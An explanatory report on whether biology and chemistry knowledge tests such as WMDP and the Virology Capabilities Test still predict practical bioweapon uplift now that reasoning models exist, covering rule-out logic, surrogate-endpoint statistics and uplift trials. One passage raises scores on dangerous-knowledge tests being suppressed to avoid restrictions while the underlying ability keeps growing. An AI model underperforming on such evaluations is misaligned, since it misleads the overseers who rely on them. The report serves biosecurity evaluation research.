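# Reasoning models and whether biology and chemistry knowledge tests still predict practical harm

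## Background: knowledge tests, reasoning models and practical uplift

AI developers and government institutes test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Many of these tests are knowledge tests, which are sets of short questions with fixed answers, usually multiple choice. They cost little, and a developer can put the same questions to every new model. Developers want to know whether a model would help a real person at a laboratory bench, but nobody can run that experiment with a weapon. The test score is therefore a proxy, a cheap measurement used in place of one that is costly, slow or dangerous.

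OpenAI released its o3 model on April 16, 2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work in virology. The experts averaged only 22.1% on the test, even with internet access and questions from their own sub-areas. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, cite this figure in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

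In May Anthropic decided to release its new model, Claude Opus 4, with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. The company applied them as a precaution, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, but that the tests then in use gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a bioweapon. These judgements are compatible, because being unable to rule out a risk is different from showing that it exists.

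### How a knowledge test works

One of the most widely used knowledge tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

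Publishing a list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. WMDP therefore tests knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as a precursor to it or one component of it, and leaves out anything that reviewers flagged as sensitive. A model's WMDP score is thus a proxy for its knowledge of more hazardous material, which is itself a proxy for its ability to help an attacker.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Li and colleagues gave the model each question with its four options, and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its answer. Blind guessing earns 25% on average, so a raw score overstates what a model knows. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the others, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. Even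 60% is too high, because a model can often rule out one or two implausible options without knowing the right one.

To take a harmless invented example, a multiple-choice test might ask whether baker's yeast dies at about 5, 20, 35 or 60 degrees Celsius. One model may choose the correct answer, 60, because many baking guides state it. It would get the same mark as a model that understands what heat does to proteins and cells and could explain why a particular loaf came out flat.

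Li and colleagues acknowledged that models that have memorised a concept may do as well on a question as models that understand it. They thought this problem might be especially bad in the biology section, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A multiple-choice question also doesn't show whether a model would pass the knowledge on in a helpful and timely way to someone planning an attack, and the questions stay fixed as threats change.

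Li and colleagues designed WMDP this way partly to test unlearning, a family of methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. The test therefore had to show that knowledge was gone. A good method should push the WMDP score down towards 25% and leave scores on general tests about the same. High scores mattered less, though the group suggested that a model above some threshold could be examined more fully, for instance by biosecurity experts trying to get dangerous help from it.

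They checked the first of the two substitutions. While writing the questions, they had set aside 122 on biology as too sensitive to publish, and they tested two openly available models on these. Each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence that WMDP scores track knowledge more hazardous than the public questions cover. The comparison doesn't test the second substitution, because both sets of questions were multiple-choice.

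Researchers disagree somewhat about how practical the questions are. Li and colleagues wrote that the biology part covers some of the know-how needed to troubleshoot experiments, but Ho and Berg thought its questions often read like a science quiz.

### What reasoning training changes

In early 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that a high score need not mean danger, because a model might lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May of that year and o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

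In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI has published only an outline of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its own in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The simplest version of that method produced a model named R1-Zero.

The model receives a question from mathematics, programming or logic and writes 16 separate responses, each with a stretch of reasoning followed by a final answer. A program checks the final answers, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout. Nobody marks the reasoning. The training then compares each response with the rest of its group, using the formula

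*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r* is the reward for that response. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives each correct response a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training raises the probability of the text in the first group and lowers that of the second, with limits on how far the model can move at once. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

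During training, R1-Zero's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although no one had asked for longer responses. The model began checking earlier steps and starting again with a different approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its responses.

Reasoning training changes the model itself, unlike a prompt that asks an ordinary model to think step by step. Researchers had known for some years that adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question, or showing the model a few worked examples, improves its answers to hard problems. These prompts only bring out habits of written reasoning that the model has already picked up from human text, which include few long searches with wrong turns and corrections. Reasoning training rewards any habit that leads to right answers,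 whether or not people write that way. In the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) described the change as a move from fast, intuitive thinking to "now also using slower, more deliberate reasoning".

Developers of reasoning models can also increase the amount of computation spent on each answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the company increased both by a further factor of ten for o3. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools, including web search and running its own code. Evaluators who report a reasoning model's score therefore also have to report how long the model could work and what tools it had. Those choices are part of elicitation, which is the use of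 prompting, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance.

Reasoning training improved results in biology and chemistry from the start, though unevenly, even though most of the training questions came from other fields. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. With one attempt per question, the chemistry score rose from 40.2% to 64.7% and the biology score from 61.6% to 69.2%. Long reasoning may help more when an answer has to be worked out than when it has to be recalled, but these scores are weak evidence for that because the biology part has only 19 questions, and a single one moves the score by about five percentage points.

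Reasoning training thus weakens the particular reassurance that WMDP's designers offered in 2024. It doesn't provide the other things needed to make a working weapon, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. It could also raise test scores faster than practical usefulness, because it rewards short final answers that a program can check, which are very close to what a knowledge test asks for.

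### Uplift, novices and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. The comparison matters because a model adds little if it only provides what any search engine would find. Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the choice affects how large it looks. If beginners succeed 5% of the time with the internet and 20% of the time with a model, their success rate is four times as high with the model, or 15 percentage points higher.

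A knowledge test measures a model working alone, whereas uplift also depends on the person using the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, pointed out that a test with one question and one reply can understate or overstate uplift. It can understate uplift because a person can question several models for hours and refine a plan as they go. But a beginner may also ask the wrong question, or fail to notice which of two confidently worded answers is wrong, and so get less help than the test score suggests.

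"Novice" can describe people with very different backgrounds, and a result for one group may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of conducting complex biological experiments. Their participants ranged from people with backgrounds in English or philosophy to science and engineering students who could program. Anthropic's ASL-3 definition refers to people with basic technical backgrounds.

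The expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. These conditions matter because a virologist can do much less with half an hour and a browser than with a week and a laboratory full of colleagues. When OpenAI announced that o1 had passed the scores of people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, it added that the model was better only at some problems that someone with a PhD would be expected to solve.

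Exams miss much of what specialists know. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is seldom written down, and it is called somatic when it is a physical skill that people learn by doing the work. A baker can explain that a dough was too wet for the flour, but has to learn the feel of properly kneaded dough by kneading it. People who doubt that language models add much to the risk of bioweapons often base their argument on somatic knowledge, which text-based tests do not measure. Ho and Berg partly accepted this objection, but replied that expert virologists do not seem to treat somatic skill as clearly more important than the other obstacles. They added that a model which does well on the tacit knowledge people can put into words should still shift a sceptic's view somewhat.

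### Ruling a danger out

Developers have mostly used knowledge tests for rule-out, which means inferring that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails a test easier than the dangerous task. If guiding a novice through a procedure requires knowing certain facts, a model without those facts cannot give the guidance. Passing the test does not show that a model has the dangerous ability, as Li and colleagues recognised when they described what low and high scores on WMDP would mean. A year later, Ho and Berg likewise described a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk and a good score as "highly ambiguous".

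Even a poor score is reassuring only if the test measured the best the model could do. A model that could answer the questions correctly can still fail if it declines to answer or the evaluator prompts it badly.

Rule-out worked for developers while models were weak. It stops working when a test is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The consequences were visible by early 2026. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international scientific assessment, multiple companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

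### A ladder of measurements

Other tests measure the potential for practical harm more directly than knowledge tests do, and the more direct they are, the more they cost to run. The baking example can illustrate each one.

| Measurement | What it would look like for bread | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model picks the temperature at which yeast dies | Whether it can apply the fact |
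| Protocol-troubleshooting test | The model reads an account of a flat loaf and identifies what went wrong | Whether it can carry a whole job through |
| Agentic task | The model finds recipes, calculates quantities with code and produces a baking schedule by itself | Whether a beginner can get this help out of it |
| Trial with people at a computer | Beginners write a baking plan, some with the model and some with the internet only | Whether the plan works in their hands |
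| Trial with people in a laboratory | The same two groups bake, and someone examines the loaves | Whether they could have obtained the kitchen and ingredients themselves |

Question format alone does not determine a test's rung. The Virology Capabilities Test is multiple choice, but it sits on the second rung because it asks about troubleshooting. One task can also belong on two rungs. Zhang and colleagues gave the same long virology design problem to novices at a computer and to four models working alone, running each model ten times.

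Companies rely heavily on automatically graded question sets because the results are easy to compare across models and companies. In the company reports that Ho and Berg examined in mid-2025, these sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Trials with people take months, and developers release new models in the meantime. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, published in February 2026, used o3, Claude Opus 4 and other models of their generation. By December 2026, the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google.

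Even the most realistic test, a wet-lab trial in which people handle real biological or chemical materials, is still a proxy for practical harm. It can test skills that written questions can't, but the materials have to be safe. Ho and Berg noted that such a trial could overstate uplift if the substitute task is too simple, or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have struggled to get. It could also understate uplift, since volunteers work for a limited time and have less reason to persist than someone set on causing harm.

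## Theory: when a test score can stand in for practical harm

### Two conditions for ruling a danger out

In 2024 Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, criticised the evidence behind OpenAI's release of o1-preview. He argued that a test can rule out practical harm only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it.

A test is easier in this sense if anyone who could do the real task would also pass the test, as any good baking teacher would pass the question about yeast. A test can fail this condition by being too hard or by requiring skills the real task doesn't. A model might fail a puzzle about elaborate pastry that takes a professional an hour and still be good at teaching bread. Righetti raised this objection to a set of puzzles about joining pieces of DNA. The designers wrote them to measure help for professional biologists, and a model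 that failed them might still be useful to a novice.

An evaluator needs an expert baseline to judge whether a model clearly fails, because even specialists rarely score 100% and some questions are faulty. Righetti noted that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, the science test on which OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, had uncontroversially correct answers. On a test with similar faults, a score of 69% might match the specialists' score.

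A hypothetical example shows why failing an easy test is much more informative than passing it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could really help a novice. A model that could help would pass the test 98% of the time. One that could not would still pass 60% of the time, because it can recall the facts but lacks something else. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's estimate falls to about 1% if the model fails and rises only to 29% if it passes. If models improve at quizzes until even the unhelpful ones pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at about 20%.

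Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when elicitation is poor. If poor elicitation makes a capable model fail the original test 30% of the time, a fail lowers the estimate only to 16%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, makes this point in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* and adds that wrongly ruling out a danger is far worse than a false alarm.

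Developers respond to each passed test by writing a harder one. Righetti had worried earlier in 2024 that a model could eventually pass them all and decision-makers would still find the evidence too thin to justify expensive precautions. He suggested working backwards from a trial that would convince people. Beginners would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months, and would have to find the method and buy the equipment themselves. People would still have to agree beforehand on what result should alarm them, and Righetti asked whether 5% of participants succeeding would be enough, or 50%.

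### Three ways the link can shift

A pass on a knowledge test would still be useful if the practical help a model gives rose in step with its score, because an evaluator could then estimate one from the other. That relationship can change when the test saturates, when training improves recall and practical skills at different rates, or when the outcome also depends on tools or users.

Saturation mostly makes a quiz understate how much risk has grown. If an old model scores 96% and a much more useful new one scores 97%, the quiz registers almost no change. In 2025, Justen found signs of saturation in three tests, including the biology part of WMDP, while top scores on questions about laboratory protocols and DNA-joining puzzles more than doubled. Readers can also overestimate risk by taking a score of 97% to mean that a model is 97% of the way to being dangerous.

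Saturation may affect only some of a test's questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a group of hard ones still did, and recent models had made most of their gains on those. An average over all the questions would partly hide those gains.

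A quiz overstates harm if training mainly improves whatever raises quiz scores, such as spotting patterns in the options, or if the answers have leaked into the training data. It understates harm if training improves planning and troubleshooting more than recall. Reasoning training could have both effects at once, and theory doesn't show which is larger. SecureBio also raises the possibility that a developer could suppress scores on a dangerous-knowledge test to avoid some restrictions, while the underlying ability kept growing.

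Most abilities may improve together, in which case the differences between them would matter less. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and where Righetti later worked, notes that scores on many tests seem to be highly correlated, even across different fields. That is some reason to expect quiz scores to remain roughly connected to practical ability. But these correlations are between tests, and success in the laboratory may depend on things that none of these tests measures.

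A quiz score usually understates the harm a model could do with tools. A model that answers questions from memory may do much better with a search engine and laboratory software, and METR points out that outside developers can take months to build good tools around a new model.

Inexperienced users tend to have the opposite effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI in a real laboratory and found that AI helped less than many experts had expected from test scores. They suggest this is partly because specialists write the test questions in technical language, so the scores don't reflect the trouble beginners have in asking the right question and judging the answer. The novices may also have used the models poorly. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells,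 the one task with enough successes to check.

If the gap exists because novices can't judge answers, quizzes will keep overstating what novices can do until models become much more reliable or better at asking for missing details. If novices just need practice with the models, the gap could close without any new model.

### When models are too alike to compare

The link between score and practical help can look weak when the models being compared are too similar, even if the link itself stays the same. Psychologists who study entrance exams call this range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which choose students by an entrance exam alone. Researchers can see every applicant's exam mark, but later performance only for those who got in.

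Researchers select models for uplift trials in a similar way. Almost every new model is tested on the quizzes, but very few are used in a trial, and Hong and colleagues chose the models in their trial for their performance on biology tests.

Let *r* be the correlation between score and practical help across all models. Let *u* be the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread across all models, with spread measured as the standard deviation. The correlation within the narrower group is then

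*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

The formula comes from splitting practical help into a part that follows the score and a part that doesn't. If the score and practical help each have a variance of 1 across all models, the score accounts for *r*² of the variance in practical help and other factors account for 1 − *r*². In the narrower group, the score's contribution shrinks to *r*²*u*², while that of the other factors stays at 1 − *r*².

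Suppose that *r* is 0.8, and that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all generations of models but only 5 among the latest ones. Then *u* is 0.25, the top of the fraction is 0.2, the bottom is √0.40 or about 0.63, and *r′* is about 0.32. Scores on the same quiz therefore account for 64% of the variation in practical help across all models, but only 10% among the latest.

Two teams could therefore find different correlations without either making a mistake. A team that studied models with twice the spread, so that *u* was 0.5, would find a correlation of about 0.55. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* describes both effects in research on job selection, where range restriction makes tests look less valid than they are and makes results differ between studies even when the tests' true validity does not.

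*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who long ago called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranked the students it had let in. Someone who concludes that knowledge tests are worthless because the correlation is weak among five leading models would be making the same mistake. But the strong correlation across generations doesn't help a developer choose between two leading models, and the relevant figure for that decision is 0.32.

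The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. That assumption fails when scores reach a ceiling, because models that differ in knowledge all get nearly full marks. No formula can recover those differences from the scores, so evaluators need harder questions.

### When a task has many steps

A quiz gives credit for each question separately, but a laboratory procedure can fail because of one bad step. If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance of finishing is about 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). At 95% per step it is about 60%, and at 99% about 90%.

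A model that is right nine times out of ten scores well on a quiz, but someone who relied on it for all ten steps of a task would fail about two times in three, so the quiz would overstate the model's practical value. Improving from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to the quiz score but makes the person about two and a half times as likely to finish. A small gain near the top of a quiz's range could therefore hide a large change in practical value. SecureBio warns of sudden jumps of this kind and compares them to the rise of AI coding agents, which spread quickly once they were good enough for many real tasks.

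Real steps are seldom independent, and people can try again. If someone notices every failure and can repeat a failed step once, a 90% chance of success per step becomes 99%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Helping a beginner notice that something has gone wrong may therefore be worth as much as giving better initial instructions, but a knowledge test measures little of this kind of help.

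One difficult step can also limit how often the whole task succeeds. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth needs a manual skill that a beginner manages 20% of the time, the beginner finishes 20% of the time, and better advice on the other nine makes no difference. Progress on individual steps therefore may not make people more likely to finish. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps but were no more likely to complete the core sequence.

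Whether a study finds uplift depends partly on the outcome it measures. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve the term "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. Under that definition, someone who goes from completing three steps to completing eight shows no real uplift if they still can't do the whole task. They may be much closer to succeeding, though, so it seems sensible to report both progress and completion.

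### How medicine tests a substitute measurement

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for strokes or deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure an outcome they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

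The statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* (Callegaro and Tibaldi, 2019) sets out a version for vaccines, where the surrogate is the measured immune response. The right-hand column below applies the same criteria to AI, with a newer model in place of the vaccine and a quiz score in place of the immune response.

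| Criterion for a vaccine trial | Equivalent for a knowledge test |
|---|---|
| Vaccinated people get the disease less often | People succeed more often with the newer model than with the older one |
| Vaccination changes the immune response | The newer model has a different score |
| People with a stronger immune response get the disease less often | People succeed more often with higher-scoring models |
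| Among people with the same immune response, vaccination makes no further difference | Among models with the same score, it makes no difference which one people use |

The last criterion is the hardest to meet because the whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. Suppose an older model and a reasoning model both score 80% on the test, but the reasoning model is much better at working out why an experiment failed. People would do better with the reasoning model despite the equal scores, so the test would fail the criterion.

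To check the last criterion, statisticians predict the outcome from the surrogate and the treatment together. They look for a clear effect of the surrogate and no detectable additional effect of the treatment. A trial can meet the second condition simply because it is too small to detect an effect, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason researchers began combining trials.

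The check can also wrongly reject a valid stand-in when the outcome is rare. Callegaro and Tibaldi simulated thousands of trials in which the immune response fully explained the vaccine's effect. When the vaccine prevented about 96% of cases, the usual analysis fitted the data badly and wrongly found an effect beyond the immune response in 34% of trials. A more flexible analysis reduced this error rate to 4%. Uplift trials could have a related problem, since very few novices complete a long laboratory task.

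Researchers now put more weight on comparisons across many trials. Manyara and colleagues distinguish associations between individuals from associations between trials. Patients with lower blood pressure may have fewer strokes, but the evidence is more convincing if treatments that lower blood pressure further also prevent more strokes. A combined analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found this association between trials for blood pressure drugs. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a larger rise in quiz scores between models brings a larger rise in uplift.

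With enough trials, researchers could also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest change in the surrogate that reliably predicts some change in the real outcome. For a quiz, this would be the smallest score increase that should lead developers to expect more uplift, but nobody has the data to calculate it.

Plausible surrogates often correlate weakly with the outcomes they stand in for. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, 52% of surrogates had a low correlation (0.7 or less) with the effect on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85. A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. The evidence that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes comes from drugs, and it doesn't establish that lowering it by an operation on the nerves of the kidneys would prevent as many. Similarly, even if researchers had shown that quiz scores predicted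 uplift for the models of 2023, they would have to check again for models with reasoning training.

The comparison with medicine is limited because cancer researchers can eventually count deaths, whereas even a laboratory trial of uplift is only another proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) suggests testing whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar safe tasks before using it to predict uplift on dangerous ones. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, far below what cancer researchers would call strong.

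### Looking for correlates of uplift

In vaccine research, "correlates of protection" are immune measurements that predict whether a vaccine works. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are test results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

The proposal is part of a wider ranking of evidence by SecureBio, which puts theoretical arguments at the bottom, then tests of models on a computer, then uplift studies in real laboratories, and finally actual attacks or near-misses involving AI. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming chat transcript, are unranked because they are more a way of presenting evidence than a separate kind of evidence. The second level, tests on a computer, ranges from school-level quizzes to long agentic tasks. Even an actual attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have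 failed without AI.

Correlates of uplift would connect the tests to the laboratory studies. Researchers would search a trial's records for difficulties that a model had helped people past or led them into, then find or write test questions about those difficulties. If a newer model answered the questions correctly and the older one did not, researchers would have a specific reason to expect the newer model to help more. They could also check whether the difference in uplift between two models matched the difference in their scores.

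Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version. They would take models for which someone has already measured uplift and fit an equation of the form

*U* ~ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ,

where *U* is the uplift ratio, each *BM* is a score on a different test, and each *β* measures how much uplift changes with that score. Developers could then estimate uplift for a new model from its test scores, and save trials with people for spot checks and worrying forecasts.

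There are far too few measurements to fit such an equation. In the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the best series on a single task covers three Claude models. Their ratios on a written task about reconstructing a virus were 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97, from the oldest model to the newest. With only three models, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and an equation with three adjustable numbers would fit any three ratios perfectly. The measurements are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic planning trial and 1.5 in another.

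Hong and colleagues, who work mostly at the research organisation Active Site, ran a far larger trial, with 153 participants over eight weeks, but it still can't show how uplift correlates with test scores across models. They randomly assigned participants to have AI or not, but let those who had it use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch at any time. They also added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial. The trial therefore gives one estimate of uplift for a changing mixture of models, which is a single point on a graph of uplift against test score.

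Sorting the participants afterwards by the model they used most wouldn't solve this, because differences in success could have causes other than the model. More able people may have preferred a particular model, or people may have changed models when they were stuck. Someone who turned to GPT-5 in August also had weeks more practice than someone who used o3 in June.

A single trial can support a comparison if it contains many randomised groups. Callegaro and Tibaldi describe how to treat each region or clinic in a vaccine trial as a small trial of its own. The equivalent here would be to assign each participant to one model at random. The groups would have to be large. Splitting the 77 participants who had AI access across four models would leave about 19 per model. Only 5% of the 77 finished the core sequence, so each model would have about one success.

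Recording how far each participant got would preserve more information than recording only who finished, as long as partial progress isn't treated as completion. In an artificial dataset of 50 small groups, Callegaro and Tibaldi found that the surrogate explained 77% of the variation in treatment effects when the outcome was a continuous measurement. When they reduced the outcome to yes or no, with very few people in the treated groups falling into one of the two categories, the standard method's estimate fell to 17%.

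### How often to run trials, and what they cost

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, and more often later, alongside the tests that developers run on every model. Each trial would check whether people were still interpreting the test scores correctly. A trial takes too long to run between the end of a model's training and its release, which may be only days or weeks apart.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, a broad set of questions on biology research, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a test cheaply, but models now beat most new tests within months, so a test's cost per useful year may be close to a trial's. SecureBio sees a larger gap, with tests costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good trial costing millions, and expects trials perhaps once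 a year. The disagreement depends partly on what a test is for. A test that only has to show that models are worse than experts stops being useful once they aren't, but one meant to track uplift can be useful for longer.

METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, because the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Adding another model once the participants are in place takes fairly few extra resources, and it would greatly speed up the search for correlates of uplift. Two trials a year that each produced one combined estimate would take five years to supply ten data points, and by then most current tests would be useless. At the same rate, trials that randomly assigned people to three models could supply more than ten in two years, if they had enough participants.

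The plan also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected from its scores, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and METR accepts that the plan does not work in that case.

Some researchers doubt that the tests are worth this much effort. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research available in late 2024 and found much of it speculative or weak in method. They knew of no experiment linking better information from a language model to success at the later stages of an attack. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps, and warned governments against requiring tests that lack theoretical validity or rigour. They also wrote that dismissing the risk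 altogether would be irresponsible.

SecureBio concedes much of this, including that the connection between test scores and harm is poorly understood. It argues that tests are affordable, comparable and repeatable, and that waiting for better evidence also has downsides. It compares the tests to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which are better than theory alone and much cheaper than trials in patients. SecureBio makes such tests and so has an interest in the matter, as do some of the critics, who include staff at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.

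The criticism is strongest against people who treat a high score as proof of danger. It is weaker against using a low score to rule out danger, because that conclusion holds however many other obstacles an attacker faces. Peppin and colleagues also relied on early studies that had found no statistically significant uplift, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who report no difference to show that any effect is too small to matter.

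SecureBio also defends using inexpensive tests to rule out dangers, but they become less useful for this as models pass more of them. It also proposes using the tests to predict uplift, which depends on a correlation between test scores and uplift that nobody has yet measured.

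## Knowledge tests repeated across model generations

Few studies have measured uplift, but researchers have given dozens of models the same knowledge-test questions. The results show which scores rose when reasoning models arrived and which had already stopped rising.

### Twenty-seven models on eight biology tests

Justen's study is especially useful because it covers models from before and after the arrival of reasoning models. It includes 27 models from the major AI companies, released between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and April 2025, when o3 came out. Justen ran each model ten times on each of eight tests to average out variation, since a model often answers the same question differently each time. Repeating a test doesn't make up for having few questions or a faulty answer key.

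Three of the eight tests resemble ordinary exams: the biology part of WMDP; the biology questions from MMLU, a large collection of academic exam questions; and PubMedQA, in which the model answers a research question from the abstract of a medical paper. The biology part of GPQA is harder. Three more tests come from LAB-Bench: LitQA2, whose answers each come from a particular research paper; CloningScenarios, a set of puzzles about joining pieces of DNA; and ProtocolQA, about faulty laboratory procedures. The last is the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test.

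On the exam-like tests, top scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the tests. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score around 90%, and a model that scores higher has probably learned some of the mistakes. WMDP's biology section left little room for improvement even before reasoning models existed. GPT-4 scored about 82% on it when Li and colleagues tested it in early 2024. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's free-to-download reasoning model.

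Top scores rose much more on the other tests. They more than doubled on the GPQA biology questions, the cloning puzzles and the protocol questions, and more than quadrupled on the virology questions. The size of each gain partly reflects where the test started, since a score of 70% cannot double. The models also improved in other ways over those two and a half years, including in their size and training data. The gains therefore don't establish that reasoning training improves problem-solving and leaves recall alone, though that explanation would fit the fact that a cloning puzzle requires following a piece of DNA through several operations and an exam question often doesn't.

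Justen also put the scores on a common scale, using the formula

(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score),

so that 0 means the same score as the experts and 1 means a perfect score. The ranking of the tests can look quite different on this scale. Ho and Berg give o3's virology score as 43.8%, about double the experts' 22.1%, but it comes to only 0.28 on Justen's scale. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the expert baseline on WMDP at 60%, and against that a score of 86% comes to 0.65. The virology test was therefore the one on which o3 beat the experts by the larger factor and also the one with more room left. Anthropic had called the virology test saturated because models now beat the experts, which Ho and Berg thought was probably a mistake for this reason.

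### When models passed the experts

By April 2025, the top models, working without tools, had scored above the expert baselines on the GPQA biology questions, the cloning puzzles and the text-only virology questions. Ho and Berg plotted results from eleven tests, combining Justen's results with company reports and a 2025 report by Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The RAND report supplied WMDP scores in both biology and chemistry. On most of the eleven tests, models scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

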